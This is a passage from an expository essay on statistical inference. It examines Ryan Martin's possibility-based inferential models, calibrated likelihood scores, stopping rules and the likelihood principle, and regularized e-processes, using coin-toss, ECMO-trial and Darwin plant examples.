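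The alternative used to compute an e-value is sometimes not a hypothesis that anyone believes. In 2005, Boris Ryabko and Viktor Monarev tested random number generators by compressing their output with standard programs such as zip. If zip shortens a string of supposed coin tosses by 10 bits, the e-value against fair tossing is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. That is strong evidence against fair tossing, although nobody believes that zip describes how the string arose. But when zip fails to shorten a string, there is little reason to conclude that the string is random. For example, zip can't compress the binary digits of π, although a short deterministic program can produce them.

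## Can possibility measures combine likelihood with guaranteed error rates?

In 1975 Debabrata Basu wished luck to colleagues who hoped to find a middle road between Bayesian and frequentist statistics, noting that "the redoubtable R. A. Fisher failed" to find one. The statistician Ryan Martin thinks that such a road exists but requires degrees of possibility instead of probabilities. His method converts the likelihood function into scores with guaranteed error rates. In its basic form, the method violates the LP. An analyst can make it satisfy the LP for any list of sampling plans she chooses, but she can conclude less as the list gets longer.

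### Possibility instead of probability

Fisher had tried to derive a probability distribution for a parameter from the data without a prior. Basu similarly suggested rescaling the likelihood function so that it totals 1 and then treating it as a probability distribution. Martin objects with an example in which a measurement with normal error and standard deviation 1 gives a reading of 7. The rescaled likelihood gives a probability of 0.08 to the hypothesis that the true value θ is between 7.7 and 8, and 0.24 to the hypothesis that it is between 7.7 and 20. But every value between 8 and 20 fits the reading worse than the values in the first range, so adding them should not make the hypothesis more compatible with the data.

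The economist G. L. S. Shackle made a related complaint in 1961. He thought a hypothesis should not lose credit for having many rivals, just as leading actors don't get less praise for sharing the stage with many extras.

A possibility measure instead gives a set of parameter values the score of its highest-scoring member. The scores come from a possibility contour, which assigns each parameter value a number between 0 and 1, with the highest score equal to 1. The relative likelihood is a possibility contour, and it gives both ranges a score of 0.78, the relative likelihood of 7.7.

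The difficulty is that the same relative likelihood can correspond to very different error rates in different problems. In another of Basu's examples, an urn holds 1,000 balls. Twenty are marked with the unknown number θ, and each of the others is marked with a different number close to 10θ. If someone draws a ball marked 1, the best-supported value of θ is 1, and 980 values near 0.1 each have a relative likelihood of 0.05. But the true value has a relative likelihood of 0.05 in 98% of draws. With a single normal measurement, the true value has a relative likelihood of 0.05 or less only 1.4% of the time.

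### Calibrating the likelihood

Martin's remedy is to replace each relative likelihood with the chance of getting one that low. Let R(x, θ) be the relative likelihood of θ after data x. The calibrated score is

π(θ) = P_θ[R(X, θ) ≤ R(x, θ)].

The values near 0.1 in the urn example now score 0.98, so the data give no reason to dismiss them. In the normal example, a value with the same relative likelihood scores 0.014.

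Calibration also quantifies Hacking's doubt about the captured tank. The likelihood ratio is 1.4 in both of his cases, but the calibrated score of the less favoured hypothesis is 0.73 for the tanks and 0.42 for the measurement.

The calibrated score is a p-value that ranks outcomes by relative likelihood, so it is valid at any sample size, meaning that the true θ scores α or less with probability at most α. Every true hypothesis contains the true θ and scores at least as high as θ does, so the chance that even one true hypothesis scores α or less is also at most α. This guarantee covers all true hypotheses at once, including one chosen after seeing the data. The false confidence theorem implies that no posterior with a density has this property. In the satellite example, an estimated distance of zero gives a collision a score of 1, however noisy the tracking data are, while the posterior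 could give a miss a probability of 99.5%.

When the sampling plan is known, this protection need not reduce precision much. *Possibilistic inferential models* reports a theorem that, under standard conditions and as the sample grows, the calibrated scores approach those based on a normal distribution with the smallest variance classical theory allows.

### The coin under each plan

After 9 heads and 3 tails, the relative likelihood of a fair coin is 0.21. With 12 planned tosses, it is that low or lower if there are at most 3 heads or at least 9. The score of a fair coin is therefore

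(299 + 299)/4096 = 598/4096 = 0.146.

Under the plan to stop at the third tail, the relative likelihood is that low if the third tail comes on toss 12 or later. It is also that low if the first three tosses are all tails, which gives a relative likelihood of 1/8. The score is

1/8 + 67/2048 = 0.158.

The two scores differ, so the method violates the LP. The third-tail plan gives the higher score, although it gave the lower one-sided p-value, because it has a 1/8 chance of ending after three tails in a row, which would be strong evidence of a bias towards tails.

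The rule for sets also has a drawback. With 12 planned tosses, the hypothesis that θ is 1/2 or less also scores 0.146, twice its p-value of 0.073, because the method controls errors in both directions. Under the third-tail plan, the hypothesis scores 0.168, which is the score of θ = 0.473. This value fits the twelve tosses worse than θ = 1/2 does but has a higher calibrated score. Martin says that calibration keeps the likelihood function's ranking of the parameter values, but with so few possible outcomes this is only roughly true.

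### Guarding against several plans

To recover the LP, Martin lists the sampling models that could have produced the observed likelihood function and gives each θ the highest score it receives under any of them:

π(θ) = largest value of P_θ[R(X, θ) ≤ R(x, θ)] over the models on the list.

If the true model is on the list, the new score is at least as high as the score under that model, so it is still valid. Anyone who uses the same list also gets the same answer under every plan on it. Guarding against both coin plans gives a fair coin a score of 0.158 and hardly widens the interval:

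| Plans covered | Score of a fair coin | 95% interval for θ |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tosses | 0.146 | 0.45 to 0.93 |
| Stop at the third tail | 0.158 | 0.47 to 0.94 |
| Both | 0.158 | 0.45 to 0.94 |
| Every stopping rule, using an e-process | at most 0.70 | 0.34 to 0.97 |

A longer list can raise the score. Suppose the experimenter might have tossed the coin 12 more times if the relative likelihood of a fair coin had been above 0.21 after the first 12. If the coin is fair, there is then a further 2.7% chance that this relative likelihood falls to that level at the second look, which raises the fair coin's score to 0.173.

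Martin considers the calculation for every possible model "computationally intimidating" and looks for an upper bound instead. He suggests, on intuition, that the largest score should not exceed the reciprocal of an e-value. For a fair coin with a uniform prior, that reciprocal is 0.70. But the bound fails if the method ranks parameter values by relative likelihood. Suppose the rule is to toss at least 12 times, then stop as soon as the relative likelihood of a fair coin is 0.21 or less. This rule could have produced the twelve tosses, and a fair coin is certain to satisfy it eventually, for the same reason that Armitage's researcher is certain to succeed. The fair coin's largest score is therefore 1. A similar rule exists for every other θ strictly between 0 and 1, so the method would rule out none of them.

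Martin (2025), in *Regularized e-processes*, gives a working version that ranks parameter values by an e-process instead of by relative likelihood. The score of θ is the largest chance, over all stopping rules, that the e-process against θ ends at least as high as the observed value. By Ville's inequality, that chance is at most 1 divided by the observed e-value. For either coin plan alone, this ranking again gives a fair coin a score of 0.146 or 0.158, depending on the plan. For all stopping rules together, the score is at most 0.70, which is also the score from Walley's second method.

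The second figure, 0.70, is larger than 0.158 because it has to cover more cases. An analyst can't choose between methods on validity alone, since a method that gives every hypothesis a score of 1 is valid but useless. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (Raner, 2026) proposes a family of criteria for comparing valid methods. One is the expected size of a method's confidence sets, averaged over all confidence levels. For 100 planned normal observations with a true mean near zero, the calibrated score gives intervals with an average width of 1.6 standard errors, while an e-process with a standard normal prior gives 5.1. At the 95% level alone the difference is smaller, 3.9 against 6.5. The e-process does worst at low confidence levels because it gives a score of 1 to every mean within about 2.1 standard errors of the sample average.

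Martin also says that his e-process method satisfies the LP because e-processes are likelihood ratios of some sort. This is true of the coin's e-process with a uniform prior, but Chugg and colleagues showed that it is not true of all e-processes. One exception is Martin's own example of estimating the median of an unknown distribution, where he compares each observation with the median of the earlier ones. The calculation uses no likelihood function, and its result can change if the same observations arrive in a different order.

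### Using partial prior knowledge

Martin's regularized e-processes recover some of the lost precision when the analyst already knows something about θ. She needs only to state limits on some probabilities, such as being at least 95% sure that θ is above 0.6, rather than a complete prior. She then multiplies the e-value against each θ by a number called a regularizer, which is larger for values of θ she considers implausible. The regularizer's average must be at most 1 under every prior consistent with those limits.

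In the coin example, she could use 10.5 for values up to 0.6 and 0.5 for higher values. The average is largest when the lower values have their full 5% probability, and then it is

0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1.

The e-value against a fair coin rises from 1.43 to 15.0, so its score falls from 0.70 to 0.066. The 95% interval changes from 0.34–0.97 to 0.48–0.98.

The guarantee is weaker in return. If the coin is fair, an experimenter who keeps tossing may have up to a 52.5% chance of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis at the 5% level. For values of θ above 0.6, the limit is 2.5%. Weighted by 0.05 and 0.95, these limits average 5%. The method is therefore reliable on average over every prior that agrees with the analyst's knowledge, but no longer for each value of θ. Martin accepts that a reader has reason to trust the result only if that knowledge is well founded.

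Martin applies the method to a follow-up of the clinical trial that Walley discussed. The new treatment, ECMO, oxygenates a newborn's blood outside the body. All nine babies who received it survived, compared with six of the ten who received the standard treatment. Based on earlier reports, Martin assumes 90% confidence that survival with ECMO is at least 80%, and 50% confidence that survival with the standard treatment is at most 30%. Without this information, his range for the expected difference in survival rates is −0.04 to 0.74. With it, the range is 0.09 to 0.82, which favours ECMO.

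However, the formula he prints is not an e-process. It compares each pair of survival rates with rates estimated from all 19 babies, so the rival rates depend on the data being evaluated. For a single baby with a true survival chance of 1/2, it gives 1.7 whether the baby lives or dies, but an e-value can't average more than 1. His formula gives 17.7 against the hypothesis that ECMO is no better than the standard treatment. Estimating each baby's survival rate only from earlier babies in the same group gives 0.81, which is no evidence against that hypothesis. The mistake does not affect his theorem about regularizers, but the two ranges do not have the guarantee he claims.

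### A high score is not support

A low score is a reason to doubt a hypothesis, but a high score only means that the data don't rule it out. If 12 planned tosses give 6 heads, a fair coin scores 1, and so does a coin with θ = 0.49.

Martin measures support for a hypothesis by subtracting the possibility score of its negation from 1. With 12 planned tosses and 9 heads, the support for θ being above 1/2 is 1 − 0.146, or 0.854. The support for θ being exactly 1/2 is zero, and would be zero even after 6 heads, but a Bayes factor can favour an exact value over its rivals. Possibility scores are therefore little help in showing that a treatment has no effect at all, though they can support the hypothesis that its effect lies within a narrow range.

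Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, regard this caution as an advantage. They prove that widening a hypothesis increases its support only if the addition removes the best remaining alternative. After the reading of 7, the support for θ being between 6 and 8 is 0.68. Extending the range to 20 leaves the support at 0.68, because values just below 6 fit as well as before. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability rises from 0.68 to 0.84. Under the possibility measure, an analyst therefore cannot build up support by joining many hypotheses that each fit poorly.

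### One parameter among several

In most studies, several parameters are unknown but only one is of interest. The set rule can be applied directly, by giving each value of that parameter the score of the highest-scoring combination of parameter values that includes it. This direct method is valid but can be very cautious. Suppose a trial estimates independent effects in ten subgroups, each with normal error. The estimate of the first effect must be 4.3 standard errors from zero for the hypothesis that the effect is zero to score 0.05. An ordinary test of one subgroup named in advance needs 1.96 standard errors, and the usual correction for ten tests needs 2.8. The direct method needs more because it also controls the error rate for every hypothesis about combinations of the ten effects.

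*Possibilistic inferential models* recommends profiling, which removes the other parameters before calibration. For each value of the parameter of interest, the analyst finds the highest relative likelihood possible under any values of the other parameters, then calculates how often the result would be that low. The review illustrates this with Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of plants, each pair made up of one cross-fertilized and one self-fertilized plant. Profiling gives the hypothesis of no average difference in height a score of 0.050, the same as the standard t-test. (The review prints 0.495, evidently a misprint.) The direct method gives about 0.13.

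Profiling remains valid with many nuisance parameters, but it can become inefficient. Suppose a laboratory measures many objects twice each to estimate its instrument's variance. Each object adds an unknown true value, and as objects are added, the best-fitting variance approaches half the correct figure. The scores then peak at the wrong variance, so a valid interval has to be wide enough to include the true one. According to the review, statisticians have so far found better rankings only case by case.

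### Who chooses the list of plans?

Martin advises an analyst to keep the list of sampling models short, because an unnecessary model can only reduce precision. This is sensible if she knows how she ran the experiment. But the wish for precision could also lead her to omit a stopping rule she might well have followed, and the error-rate guarantee does not cover rules outside the list.

The choice also limits how far the method satisfies the LP. An analyst who lists only the two original coin plans reports 0.158 for a fair coin, while one who thinks the experimenter might have made a second batch of 12 tosses reports 0.173. They agree about the tosses and the likelihood function but disagree about what would have happened if the tosses had come out differently, which should be irrelevant under the LP.

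Martin and colleagues think the LP may be worth satisfying when an experiment's design is too poorly described for anyone to know what else could have happened, but not in general. A regulator who reviews many such experiments could publish a single list of stopping rules, so that no sponsor could shorten it to suit a result. The list would have to include the rules that sponsors actually follow. If some sponsors keep testing without limit, only the e-process version would protect the regulator.
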